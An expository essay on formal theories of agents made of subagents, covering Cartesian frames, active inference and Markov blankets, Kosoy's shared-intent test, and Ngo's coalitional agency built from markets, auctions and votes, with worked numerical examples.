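One approach starts from what agents can do. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of states its environment might be in, and · is a function from A × E to W. For each option a and environment state e, a · e is the world that results. The frames are called Cartesian because each one sharply separates an agent from its environment. The theory assumes that the agent can freely choose any option in A.

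Suppose Alice and Bob are having lunch together. Alice chooses whether they eat in the park or in a hall, Bob chooses whether to bring salad or soup, and the weather may be sunny or rainy. If we treat the pair as one agent, it has four options and its environment has two states:

| The pair's option | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Park and salad | Salad in the sun | Salad in the rain |
| Park and soup | Soup in the sun | Soup in the rain |
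| Hall and salad | Salad indoors | Salad indoors |
| Hall and soup | Soup indoors | Soup indoors |

Alice's own frame contains the same outcomes, but Bob is now part of the environment:

| Alice's option | Salad, sun | Salad, rain | Soup, sun | Soup, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Salad in the sun | Salad in the rain | Soup in the sun | Soup in the rain |
| Hall | Salad indoors | Salad indoors | Soup indoors | Soup indoors |

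The pair can make sure of soup indoors. Alice can't, because Bob may bring salad, but she can make sure that nobody gets wet.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat two frames as equivalent if they match after all repeated rows and columns are deleted. If two options lead to the same outcome in every environment, the choice between them makes no difference. Alice's table has no repeated rows or columns, so there is nothing to delete.

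This changes if we describe the outcomes in less detail. Suppose we record only whether the two of them get wet. In the pair's table, the dish no longer matters, so two rows remain. In Alice's table, the dish no longer matters either, so two columns remain. Both frames shrink to the same one:

| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| **Park** | Dry | Wet |
| **Hall** | Dry | Dry |

At this level of detail, Alice has exactly as much power as the pair. Bob has none, because his two options lead to the same outcomes whatever Alice does and whatever the weather is. A part's power relative to the whole therefore depends on which differences between outcomes an observer records.

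### Members and commitments

The formal definition of a subagent puts one frame inside another. Let D = (A, E, ·) be the larger agent's frame, and let Z = (B, F, ⋆) be a frame whose outcomes are the options in A. Plugging Z into D gives a frame with options B and environments F × E, in which the outcome is

(b ⋆ f) · e

A frame C is a subagent of D if it is equivalent to a frame that one can build in this way.

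In the lunch example, Z describes how Alice and Bob together determine what the pair does. Alice chooses a place b, Bob chooses a dish f, and b ⋆ f is one of the pair's four options, such as "park and soup". That option and the weather e determine the outcome. This construction gives Alice's table, so Alice is a subagent of the pair.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an equivalent definition that uses maps between frames. Suppose Alice faces soup and rain. Her "park" can be matched with the pair's "park and soup", and her "hall" with the pair's "hall and soup". When it rains, each of these two options for the pair gives the same outcome as Alice's matching option does when she faces soup and rain. C is a subagent of D if every situation in C has a matching like this that works in all of D's environments.

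Alice is a *multiplicative* subagent. A team has options X × Y and environment Z, where X is one member's set of options, Y is the other's, and Z now stands for a set of environments. The first member has options X and environment Y × Z. Going from the team to this member moves the other member's choice from the rows of the table to the columns. The word "multiplicative" fits because the pair's four options are the product of Alice's two and Bob's two.

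An *additive* subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. If Alice and Bob promise to eat in the hall, only the last two rows of the pair's table remain. The weather no longer matters, because the sun and rain columns are now identical, and the frame reduces to a single column. The pair after the promise is an additive subagent of the pair before it, because adding back the missing options would restore the original. Likewise, Odysseus tied to the mast is an additive subagent of Odysseus before his crew tied him up. The framework can therefore describe a person's earlier and later selves as well as the members of a team.

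Every subagent is one of these two kinds or a combination of them. Suppose Bob could also have brought fish, giving the pair six options, but they promised the owner of the hall not to bring any. The promise leaves the pair with four options, and Alice is a member of that restricted pair. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent can be obtained from the larger agent this way, by first removing options and then picking out a member. They also prove that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent of the whole. A personal assistant in the sales department is therefore a subagent of both the department and the company, though not of the finance department.

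In Arrow's theorem, the members and the group all rank the same list of options, but here the group can have options that no member has. For example, no member acting alone can choose "hall and soup", and a theory of voting would apply only if that option were first added to every member's list to be ranked.

### What frames leave out

Alice, the pair, and the pair after its promise are all frames over the same set of worlds, so the theory is scale-free. But Kulveit thinks frames are better suited to representing actions than beliefs, goals or intentions.

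An example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows how much is missing. A driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and the numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The frame doesn't determine which road she takes. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of sun and a 20 per cent chance of rain, the seaside road is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 to her, and she takes it. If she thinks sun and rain are equally likely, the seaside road is worth 4, and she takes the highway. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they need to add probabilities to the theory before they can use it to describe an agent as maximising expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add, since the worlds in a frame can already be numbers.

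They hope that frames will help people ask how much a group suffers when some members have different values, and which members are most important to keep aligned. Answering those questions also requires goals.

Because a frame doesn't include beliefs or goals, it doesn't distinguish a composite agent from an arbitrary collection of parts. The mathematics allows the second member of Alice's team to be the weather instead of Bob. The resulting agent, "Alice and the weather", could decide whether it rains in the park, but it could choose soup-proof clothing no better than before. Alice would be a multiplicative subagent of it. The theory describes what this agent could do if it existed, but doesn't explain why we shouldn't expect it to exist.

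### Goals as predictions

Active inference treats goals as a special kind of belief. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed it from the idea that the brain constantly predicts sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or, as Kulveit explains in the AXRP interview, act to make it come true. In his example, he predicts that he will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but his hand is empty. He could revise the prediction or pick up the cup. If he picks up the cup, his brain works out the most likely position of his muscles given that he will be holding it, and his muscles move to match.

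The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the old philosophical point that a belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a person with an unmet desire tries to change the world. If beliefs and desires are both predictions, something has to determine which predictions change. Active inference uses some predictions that experience can't revise, which its literature calls *fixed priors*. For example, evolution may have fixed the expectation that body temperature stays near normal. A person who gets cold can't learn to expect being cold, so she has to warm up. From this she may learn to expect to wear a sweater whenever she goes out in autumn, and this expectation makes her pick one up at the door. Without fixed predictions, Kulveit says, the system would merely try to make its surroundings more predictable.

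An observation's *surprise* measures how badly it fits an agent's expectations, and is the negative logarithm of the probability they give it. Suppose a man has a fixed expectation that he will taste tea this afternoon with probability 0.9 and not taste it with probability 0.1. Tasting tea then has a surprise of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and not tasting it has a surprise of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. If he goes to the kitchen, he will get tea with probability 0.8, so his expected surprise is 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30 ≈ 0.54. If he stays in his chair, somebody will bring him tea with probability 0.2, so his expected surprise is about 1.86. He goes to the kitchen because that has the lower expected surprise.

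An expected utility maximiser would make the same choice if its utilities were ln 0.9 and ln 0.1. Active inference differs in also valuing actions that teach the agent something, such as looking in the cupboard to see whether there is any tea. It also replaces surprise, which is usually too hard to calculate, with a quantity called *variational free energy*:

free energy = surprise + error in the agent's beliefs

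The error is never negative, so free energy is at least as large as surprise. The agent can reduce free energy by improving its beliefs or by acting to get less surprising observations.

Kulveit likes this approach because it is meant to express everything as one type of object, roughly a belief. A company could have beliefs that differ from its employees', and its wish for loyal employees could be a prediction about them that it acts to make true. He isn't sure that the most ambitious versions of the approach, which cover all living things, will succeed. He doesn't take the theory's untidiness as strong evidence against it, and he compares it to quantum physics in the 1920s, when physicists were still working out which of their formulations were equivalent.

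### Markov blankets

A theory that applies to cells, people and companies has to determine where each of them ends. Active inference does this with a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* writes the condition as

p(outside, inside | blanket) = p(outside | blanket) × p(inside | blanket)

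This means that for someone who knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside.

The idea of a Markov blanket comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on probability. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a version of his burglar alarm example. A neighbour, John, phones if he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. A burglary makes a call from John more likely. The alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of John's call, so if you already know whether the alarm went off and how bad his tinnitus is, knowing about the burglar doesn't help you predict the call. If, on nights when the alarm rings and John's ears are fine, there is a burglar half the time and John phones 80 per cent of the time, then by the formula both happen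 on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of those nights.

In active inference, the blanket consists of sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. For a brain, these are the sense organs and the muscles. For a bacterium, they are the cell membrane and the protein filaments beneath it.

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, describe how systems with blankets can assemble into a larger system with a blanket of its own, as cells do in an organism. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out which of the smaller systems' variables form the larger blanket and which become internal. In a company, for example, the sales department's phone line to customers faces outwards, while its messages to the production department face inwards. Together, the outward-facing parts of all the departments' blankets form the company's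 blanket. The messages between departments, and whatever goes on within each department, become internal to the company. Under suitable conditions, one can then describe the company as an active inference agent too, with the same kinds of variables as its departments.

This makes active inference scale-free, but it doesn't explain how the company's goals relate to those of its departments. The relationship is simple when all the members have the same model of the world, including the same expectations about what they will observe. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* reports that the group's free energy is then lowest exactly when each member's is. Such a group resembles a team with a shared goal, which most groups do not.

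### A simulated group of gamblers

In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to compare the model that describes a group to the models of its members. The group played a gambling machine with three arms. One arm had a 0.8 probability of giving the outcome that members usually preferred, and the other two each had a probability of 0.2. The members knew these probabilities from the start.

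A sensory part passed each result to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members, who each voted for an arm. An active part then chose which arm to pull, with each arm's probability equal to its share of the votes. The group's observations and actions therefore formed its blanket. The researchers used only these to estimate what kind of single agent the group resembled, as a psychologist might fit a model to a person's choices. They focused on *action precision*, which measures how reliably an agent takes the action it considers best. An agent with very low precision acts almost at random.

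They ran four experiments:

| Change to the group | Estimated precision of the group |
|---|---|
| All members identical | Same as each member's |
| Members differ in precision | Rises with the members' average, but less than proportionally |
| The arm with the most votes always wins | Much higher than the members' average |
| Members want different outcomes | Much lower than the members' average |

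The result for identical members follows from the voting rule, under which the group picks each arm with probability equal to its share of the votes. If each member picks the best arm with probability 0.6, that arm gets 60 per cent of the votes on average, so the group also picks it with probability 0.6. If the most popular arm always wins instead, the members' mistakes largely cancel out. When 100 members each pick the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2, the best arm is almost certain to get the most votes. A group of hesitant members can therefore look like one very decisive agent.

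The experiment with conflicting preferences matters most for Kulveit's requirement that a theory describe conflict. When members' votes contradict one another, the fitted model describes the group as a single agent that acts erratically, even if every member knows exactly what it wants. Waade and colleagues note that an agent that doesn't care which outcome it gets also behaves randomly, so an observer can't distinguish it from an agent with very low precision by behavior alone. A divided committee can therefore look the same as an indifferent individual from outside its blanket, and an observer has to look inside to see the conflict.

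The simulation shows that the comparison is possible in a case the researchers designed to be easy. They built the group's blanket by hand and used the same type of model for the members and the group. In most real groups, the members face quite different problems from the group's. A clerk who approves invoices, for example, isn't solving a small version of the company's problem. Waade and colleagues also leave open whether the free energy in the group's model equals the sum of its members' free energies.

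### Boundaries in a model and in the world

If the theory alone were enough to find blankets, it might also be enough to determine which collections of things are agents. Friston tried something like this in a 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", which Bruineberg and colleagues examine. Particles moved in a fluid and affected one another over short distances, but a third of them had no electrochemical influence on the rest. Once the soup had settled, Friston recorded which particles influenced which others electrochemically. He labelled the eight most densely connected particles as internal and used Pearl's definition to find their blanket. In a picture of the soup, the blanket particles formed a ring around the internal ones, like a cell membrane.

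Bruineberg and colleagues are not surprised by the ring, since the particles affected only their neighbours. They also point out that the result depended heavily on the modeller's choices. Friston decided which particles were internal, and he counted electrochemical influences but not the mechanical forces that were also in the simulation. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have changed the network and could have changed the blanket.

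Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish *Pearl blankets*, which are features of a model, from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be physical boundaries in the world. They think the literature often treats the first as if they were the second. This is like confusing a contour line on a map, which is only a tool for drawing the landscape, with a mountain, which is part of it. In a manuscript version of the article, they present this as a dilemma. Researchers can use blankets as a harmless statistical tool, but this doesn't settle where a mind or an organism ends. Or they can add assumptions about how blankets correspond to real boundaries, but then their conclusions depend mostly on those assumptions, which the mathematics can't justify.

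Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that people shouldn't draw conclusions about the world from a blanket that is only a tool. But they think there is a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real, rather than a sharp division. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) objects from the other side, arguing that even if Friston blankets exist, they don't do what the theory's supporters need.

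Modellers often have to choose the blanket themselves. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) gives the example of a rat in a T-shaped maze, where researchers usually start with the rat because it is what moves. The article argues that an organism has several blankets and that the appropriate one depends on the goal. The choice matters because a modelled agent can't form beliefs about anything its blanket leaves out.

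An observer can still use a blanket to predict what a company will do, because on the intentional stance a description doesn't have to mark a physical boundary to be useful. But the objection weakens the case for using blankets to tell composite agents from crowds. The people standing in the doorways of a shopping mall might form a rough blanket between the shoppers inside and the street, but the crowd would still have no goal worth ascribing to it. The same is true of a lectern, even though its boundary is stable.

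### Kosoy's test for shared intent

In a comment on Kulveit's dialogue, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a small mathematical test directly for beliefs and goals. The earlier example in which two players each flip a coin comes from the same comment. An agent chooses a decision d from a set D, and d and the state of the world w together determine the probability of each outcome. The decision shows intent if an observer can ascribe to the agent some utility function u, and some belief about how likely each state of the world is given each decision, under which d has a higher expected utility than every other decision in D.

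It has to be strictly higher, or an observer could make any decision pass by ascribing equal value to every outcome.

The test applies to groups in the same way. The group's decision is the combination of its members' decisions, and everyone outside the group counts as part of the world. Alice's frame also treated Bob as part of the world, but Kosoy's version adds beliefs and utilities.

Take the two players who each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. Suppose Alice wants the results to match and believes that if she chooses heads or tails, Bob will show the opposite side. Choosing heads or tails gives her no chance of a match, while flipping gives her a one-half chance, so flipping is her single best decision. Bob wants the results to differ and believes that Alice will copy him if he chooses heads or tails. Flipping is therefore his single best decision too, so both players pass.

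The pair fails when both flip a coin, because some combination of choices without a coin flip is always worth at least as much. No belief about the world can change this, since nothing outside the pair affects the result. The pair also fails for the same reason when only one of them flips, so of its nine possible joint decisions, only the four without a coin flip remain.

A pair whose members both flip can still count as an agent, depending on what else is in its world. Suppose a guard outside the pair tries to guess their combination, and they want the guess to be wrong. An observer could ascribe to them the belief that the guard will foresee any definite choice and, if only one of them flips, will name one of the two possible results. Under that belief, the guard would always catch them if neither flips, half the time if one flips, and a quarter of the time if both flip, so two flips are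 the pair's single best decision.

The test is also easy to pass, because the observer can ascribe whatever utilities fit. Two strangers in a mall, one buying bread and the other milk, count as a pair that wants one of each. Two Hi-Lo players who both choose Low count as a pair that wants to choose Low. As with the lectern, these descriptions explain a past decision but don't help an observer predict the next one. Kosoy presents the model as extremely simplistic and thinks a full version would need a better theory of single agents.

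### What one theory for every level may miss

A scale-free theory can produce results that hold at many levels. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) describes both cells in an organ and soldiers in a platoon as having policies, meaning ways of responding to what happens. The policies of the parts together give rise to a policy of the whole. Bennett argues mathematically that a system adapts more efficiently if it delegates control to lower levels. He also finds that if a collective constrains its parts too tightly, it can reach a state analogous to cancer, in which cells that are cut off from the rest of the body return to more primitive behaviour. The equivalent in a company might be a department with so many rules that it looks after itself instead of trying to help the company.

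This comes closer than Cartesian frames to describing a whole that gains control at its parts' expense, but the results are purely theoretical. Bennett's military example is a Nordic battalion in Bosnia in the 1990s. Its units had more freedom to depart from their orders than Dutch forces in the region, and the battalion was more effective. That fits the theory, but other differences between the two forces could also explain it.

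There is also reason to doubt that the same principles can explain why parts work together at every level, though natural selection might be one that does. Ants in a colony mostly cooperate because they survive or die out together. A company can plan ten years ahead if no competitor could bankrupt it before then. In both cases, the agent's behavior depends on which group selection acts on and over what period, and a scale-free theory could include these factors.

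But this doesn't explain how millions of people who will never meet can build a country or send astronauts to the moon. People may manage this partly because they are intelligent enough to extend the values they learned among family and friends to strangers. Ants don't do this, so a theory that described ants and citizens in exactly the same terms would leave it out.

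## Markets, auctions and votes inside one agent

Richard Ngo also wants a scale-free theory, but he thinks active inference leaves out conflict. As he understands it, the goals inside an active inference agent cooperate, whereas separate agents can compete. A theory that describes people, companies and countries in the same terms should allow as much rivalry inside an agent as between agents. In March 2025 he outlined such a theory, called *coalitional agency*. In it, each agent is a set of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each subagent is a smaller set of the same kind. The subagents make decisions through procedures that make honesty the best strategy for each of them.

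One critic pointed out that if every agent consisted of agents, the subdivision would never end. Ngo replied that it ends with subagents whose tasks are too simple to require new concepts. For example, a subagent that picks up a cup needs to look only about a second ahead. An observer can treat it as an ordinary expected utility maximiser that assigns a utility of 1 to picking up the cup, 0 to failing and −10 to knocking it over.

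Kulveit calls the subject "hierarchical agency", a term that Ngo likes less. A theory can be hierarchical without being scale-free, for example if it has three layers that do different jobs. Coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as an alliance divides into countries and a country into provinces. But the word "coalition" suggests members who joined because it suited them, which fits badly with Kulveit's interest in wholes that gain agency at their parts' expense. The two agree on the main point. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo expects economics, sociology and politics to help research on AI alignment, because he thinks the principles of agency are the same at every scale.

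### Why agree on a procedure

Harsanyi's theorem implies that a group of utility maximisers should adopt a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo thinks they would often do better to agree on a way of making decisions, mainly because they can't foresee every choice they will face.

Suppose Alice and Bob are moving in together. They could write down what to do in every possible situation, but they would never finish. Agreeing on weights for their utilities would settle every case, but as with the cake, it might leave one of them with nothing, and each would have to trust what the other said about their preferences. Or they could agree that Alice decides about the kitchen and Bob about the living room. If Bob then inherits a piano, this agreement covers it, although neither had thought about pianos. Ngo's other simple examples include voting between two options, drawing lots for who decides,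 and letting one subagent choose who decides.

Ngo's earlier essay *Coalitional agency* gives another reason to avoid fixed goals: an agent's concepts change. A medieval believer might want above all for his soul to go to heaven. If he later concludes that there are no souls, he can drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. An agent with a fixed goal could do neither, and would have to keep asking what would be best if heaven existed.

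Ngo's essay treats goals as subagents that understand their own situation and try to preserve themselves. He acknowledges that this is speculative, especially for simple goals, and that nothing outside the agent enforces the bargains between them. He suggests that an agent which breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This idea resembles Ainslie's account of willpower. Ngo presents it as something to investigate rather than a solution. He also worries about a problem that the economist Robin Hanson has described in organisations. If everyone has a say in every decision, the boundaries between their jobs break down and the organisation works worse and worse.

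Ngo proposes that a market sets the agent's beliefs, an auction chooses its actions, and a vote determines what it values.

### Beliefs as market prices

In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a ticket costs 0.6, the market as a whole gives the event a probability of 0.6.

Suppose two traders have 50 each. The first gives an event a probability of 0.8, and the second gives it 0.4. Each of them divides their money between tickets for the event and tickets against it, in proportion to their beliefs:

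| | Stake on the event | Stake against it | Wealth if it happens | Wealth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 40 | 10 | 66.7 | 25 |
| Second trader | 20 | 30 | 33.3 | 75 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

Of the 100 staked, 60 is on the event, so its price is 0.6, the average of the two beliefs. If the event happens, the traders share the 100 in proportion to their stakes on it, so the first gets 40/60 and the second 20/60.

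A single person who thinks the two traders are equally likely to be right gives the event a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If it happens, she uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to raise her probability that the first trader is right to 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 = 2/3. This equals the first trader's new share of the wealth. If each trader gives the next event the same probability as before, its price will be 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

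*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that this works for any number of traders who follow the Kelly rule, a way of betting that makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The paper also reports a simulation of 100 traders who started with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 trials, the richest traders were those who gave it a probability of about 2/3, so the market had learned from the trials without any trader changing their beliefs.

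The market also forecasts almost as well as its best trader. If a forecast's error is measured as surprise, as in active inference, the market's total error exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. With 100 traders who start with equal wealth, this limit is about 4.6, no matter how many events they bet on or how those events turn out.

Ngo prefers a market to an average weighted by each subagent's confidence, because a subagent could gain influence over the average by exaggerating its confidence, but would lose money by doing so in a market. However, the proofs assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is reasonable for one trader among hundreds but not for one of two. If the first trader knew the second's stakes, she could expect her wealth to grow faster by staking about 34.5 on the event instead of 40. The price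 would then be about 0.55 rather than the average of their beliefs.

### Traders in mathematical claims

Markets can also give probabilities to mathematical claims. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth binary digit of π might reasonably think it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that a rational agent knows everything that follows from what it already knows, and the digit follows from the definition of π.

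Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues set out a way to do without this assumption in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their method, often called Garrabrant induction, works like this:

1. Every day, each sentence of a logical language has a price between 0 and 1. If the price is 0.75, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75 per cent.
2. Traders, which are computer programs, respond to these prices with orders to buy or sell shares. Roughly speaking, a share pays 1 if someone proves the sentence.
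3. A separate process keeps proving new theorems, which gradually reveals which shares were worth buying.
4. The reasoner simulates more and more traders and sets each day's prices so that their combined orders can gain almost nothing.

Suppose the price of "this digit is 1" is 0.7 for each of many distant binary digits of π. A trader who sells a share in each sentence receives 0.7 and pays out 0.5 on average, so he gains about 0.2 a share. To stop him from doing this forever, the market has to lower its price towards 0.5. Trading also makes the prices consistent with one another. If a sentence costs 0.7 and its negation costs 0.5, anyone can sell both for 1.2 and pay out only 1.

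The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader whose program runs reasonably fast can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that a computer can always produce prices that satisfy it. But the criterion concerns the long run, so prices may be far off for a long time before the traders correct them.

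### Choosing actions by auction

Ngo doesn't think a prediction market should choose actions. Someone who expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any small part of it, but carrying out the plan means coordinating every part, which requires control over many actions at once. Following the subagent that promises the best result would reward exaggeration, so Ngo suggests making subagents bid for the right to act.

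Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, work out a method of this kind. Their agent faces one decision after another, and each choice brings a reward between 0 and 1. It considers many *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent itself also estimates what it will get each time. To count as rational, it must satisfy two conditions:

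- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have a reason to reject it. The agent has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total by which the rewards in these tests fall short of its promises must grow without limit.

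An auction satisfies both. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and takes the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

For example, one hypothesis might recommend a fish restaurant and promise 0.9, although lunch there is worth only 0.5. Another recommends a soup bar and promises 0.6, which is what lunch there is worth. If each begins with a wealth of 2, the auctions go like this:

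| Day | Wealth of "fish" | Bid of "fish" | Bid of "soup" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After four disappointing lunches, "fish" can no longer afford to outbid "soup". But the fish restaurant might improve, so the agent must keep giving it another chance. The full method therefore also gives every hypothesis a small allowance each day. For example, the tenth hypothesis on the agent's list could receive 1/(10² × n) on day n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, so a rejected hypothesis can always save enough to win again. But the allowances for all the hypotheses total at most about 1.64/n on day n, so the average daily loss they can cover shrinks toward zero.

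The method deters hypotheses from promising too much, but not too little. "Soup" could bid 0.51 on day 5 and still win, making a profit of 0.09. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this kind of auction for its simplicity and note that a second-price auction, like the one for the meeting room, would also work. The choice of auction would matter more if the hypotheses were subagents that wanted wealth, but in this theory they just follow fixed rules.

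The theory can handle choices that depend on predictions of the agent itself. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing otherwise. An agent that knows what each option is worth and always picks the better one runs into a contradiction. If it is going to choose A, then B is worth 1, so it should choose B. But if it is going to choose B, then B is worth nothing, so it should choose A. An agent that learns by auction avoids this problem because it never has to work out what reward it would have received from an option it didn't choose. The hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5 is right every time it is tested, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and ends up choosing A almost every time.

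This doesn't solve the problem of separate agents choosing together. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two of these agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle very close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, they can learn to cooperate and get 8 each, because defecting guarantees only 6. But in Hi-Lo, neither choice guarantees more than 0, so they can also settle close to always choosing Low.

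The theory has other limits. The agent tries to maximise only the reward from its present decision, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. The theory doesn't yet make the agent's estimates fit together logically in the way Garrabrant induction does, which Oesterheld and colleagues list as an open question. Ngo's proposal would need both.

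### Societies that learned to act

Programmers were using auctions to choose actions long before this theory. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces the idea from simple rules that paid to post messages on a shared board to Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" of the 1990s, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In the version that *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes, the highest bidder "owns" the world for one step. It pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, and receives any reward plus the next owner's payment. Rich agents can create offspring, and earlier versions removed agents that ran out of money.

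These payments can reward an agent for a step that is useful only later. Suppose a robot has to open a door and then walk to a goal worth 0.8. Once the door is open, an agent that knows how to walk to the goal will pay up to 0.8 for control of the robot. The agent that opens the door can therefore expect to sell control for up to 0.8, although opening the door brings no reward itself.

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) wanted a society of such agents to make the same choices as the best possible single agent. Agents in a second-price auction do best by bidding what control is worth to them, but bids can become inflated when control is sold over several steps. If the next winner pays only the second-highest bid while the previous owner receives the highest, the winner can bid 100 at no extra cost. The door-opener then thinks that opening the door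 is worth 100. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

Chang and colleagues solve this by giving each agent a clone that can do exactly the same thing. If both bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives. Clones also introduce competition. Without them, an agent to whom control is worth 1 might bid 100 while an agent to whom it is worth 2 bids 0. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, since the second would have to pay 100 to win, so the agent that values control less keeps it. Chang and colleagues prove that, with clones, every agent bidding the full long-run value of its action is a Nash equilibrium, and that the society then acts as the best single agent would. The proof doesn't show that agents will learn to bid this way.

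They tested this in several experiments:

- In a row of positions with a reward of 0.8 at the far end, societies without clones failed to learn the best route. The best results came from a society with clones in which sellers received only the second-highest bid, which was what buyers paid.
- In a two-room maze, the society chose among ready-made skills, such as opening a door. When the researchers moved the reward from a green goal to a blue one, it adapted much faster than a single learner with the same skills.
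- In a task with shifted and rotated handwritten digits, the society learned to move them into positions where an existing program could recognise them. Its average score was 0.933 out of 1.

These bidders are very simple subagents. Each can do only one thing, but we can predict its bid by ascribing to it a wish for profit and a belief about what control is worth. Chang and colleagues leave for future work the case that matters most for a scale-free theory, a society made up of other societies.

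In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced the simple bidders with language models given different instructions, such as to plan, carry out or check a solution. Each could write only short answers. On a set of mathematics problems, their best society scored 57.0 per cent, compared with a reported 51.9 per cent for the same model working alone without these restrictions. But the average over several runs was 43.9 per cent, below the single model's score. On financial research questions, the society scored 60 per cent and the single agent 45 per cent.

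The agents don't choose their bids. A new agent receives a fixed bid slightly above its highest rival's, so the society tries it at least once, and it leaves the society if it goes bankrupt. This market selects useful members, which is a weaker property than giving them a reason to be honest.

### Voting on what to value

A forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, and a plan's reward can be compared with what its supporters promised. But someone first has to decide what counts as a good result, and no later event will show whether that decision was correct. Ngo therefore proposes that subagents vote on values, and he favours random ballot because it encourages compromise. The vote gives each outcome a probability, and the agent can judge a plan by how close its likely results come to those probabilities. This resembles active inference, which also treats goals as predictions.

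One commenter suggested using a second market instead. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, the expected utility of an event is the ratio of two numbers that both behave like probabilities. One measures how likely the event is and the other, roughly, how much it should happen. If these are 0.5 and 0.6, the expected utility is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A market could set each number. But the commenter acknowledged that bets in the second market could be settled only by what the coalition itself eventually decided to value.

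### Would bargaining lead to this?

A procedure isn't necessarily an agent. "I cut, you choose", like David and John's pizza contract, has no beliefs or goals of its own. Ngo's combination of procedures is meant to have both, with the market's prices as the whole agent's beliefs and the results of the votes as its goals.

His *coalitional agency hypothesis* is that two different starting points lead to the same kind of agent. He expects that utility maximisers would often choose something like this combination if they could bargain ideally over how to make joint decisions. Active inference agents would also arrive at it if someone changed them so that their parts gained nothing from being dishonest when they conflict.

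As evidence, Ngo offers Critch's result that people with different beliefs should let influence shift towards whoever predicts better, as wealth does in a prediction market. The result supports only part of the hypothesis, because it doesn't cover auctions or votes. It also describes people who agree on a complete policy in advance, which Ngo thinks real bargainers can't do.

Nobody has proved that bargainers would choose these procedures, or shown which procedures that reward honesty come closest to an ideal bargain. It is also unclear whether the procedures would still reward honesty when combined. Suppose the event in the earlier market is rain, and the first trader wants a picnic that will go ahead only if the price of rain is no higher than 0.5. She can bring the price down to exactly 0.5 by staking 30 on rain instead of 40. This lowers her expected wealth only from 58.3 to 56, so she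 may think the picnic is worth the loss. Ngo describes the work as tentative and has invited mathematicians to help make it rigorous.

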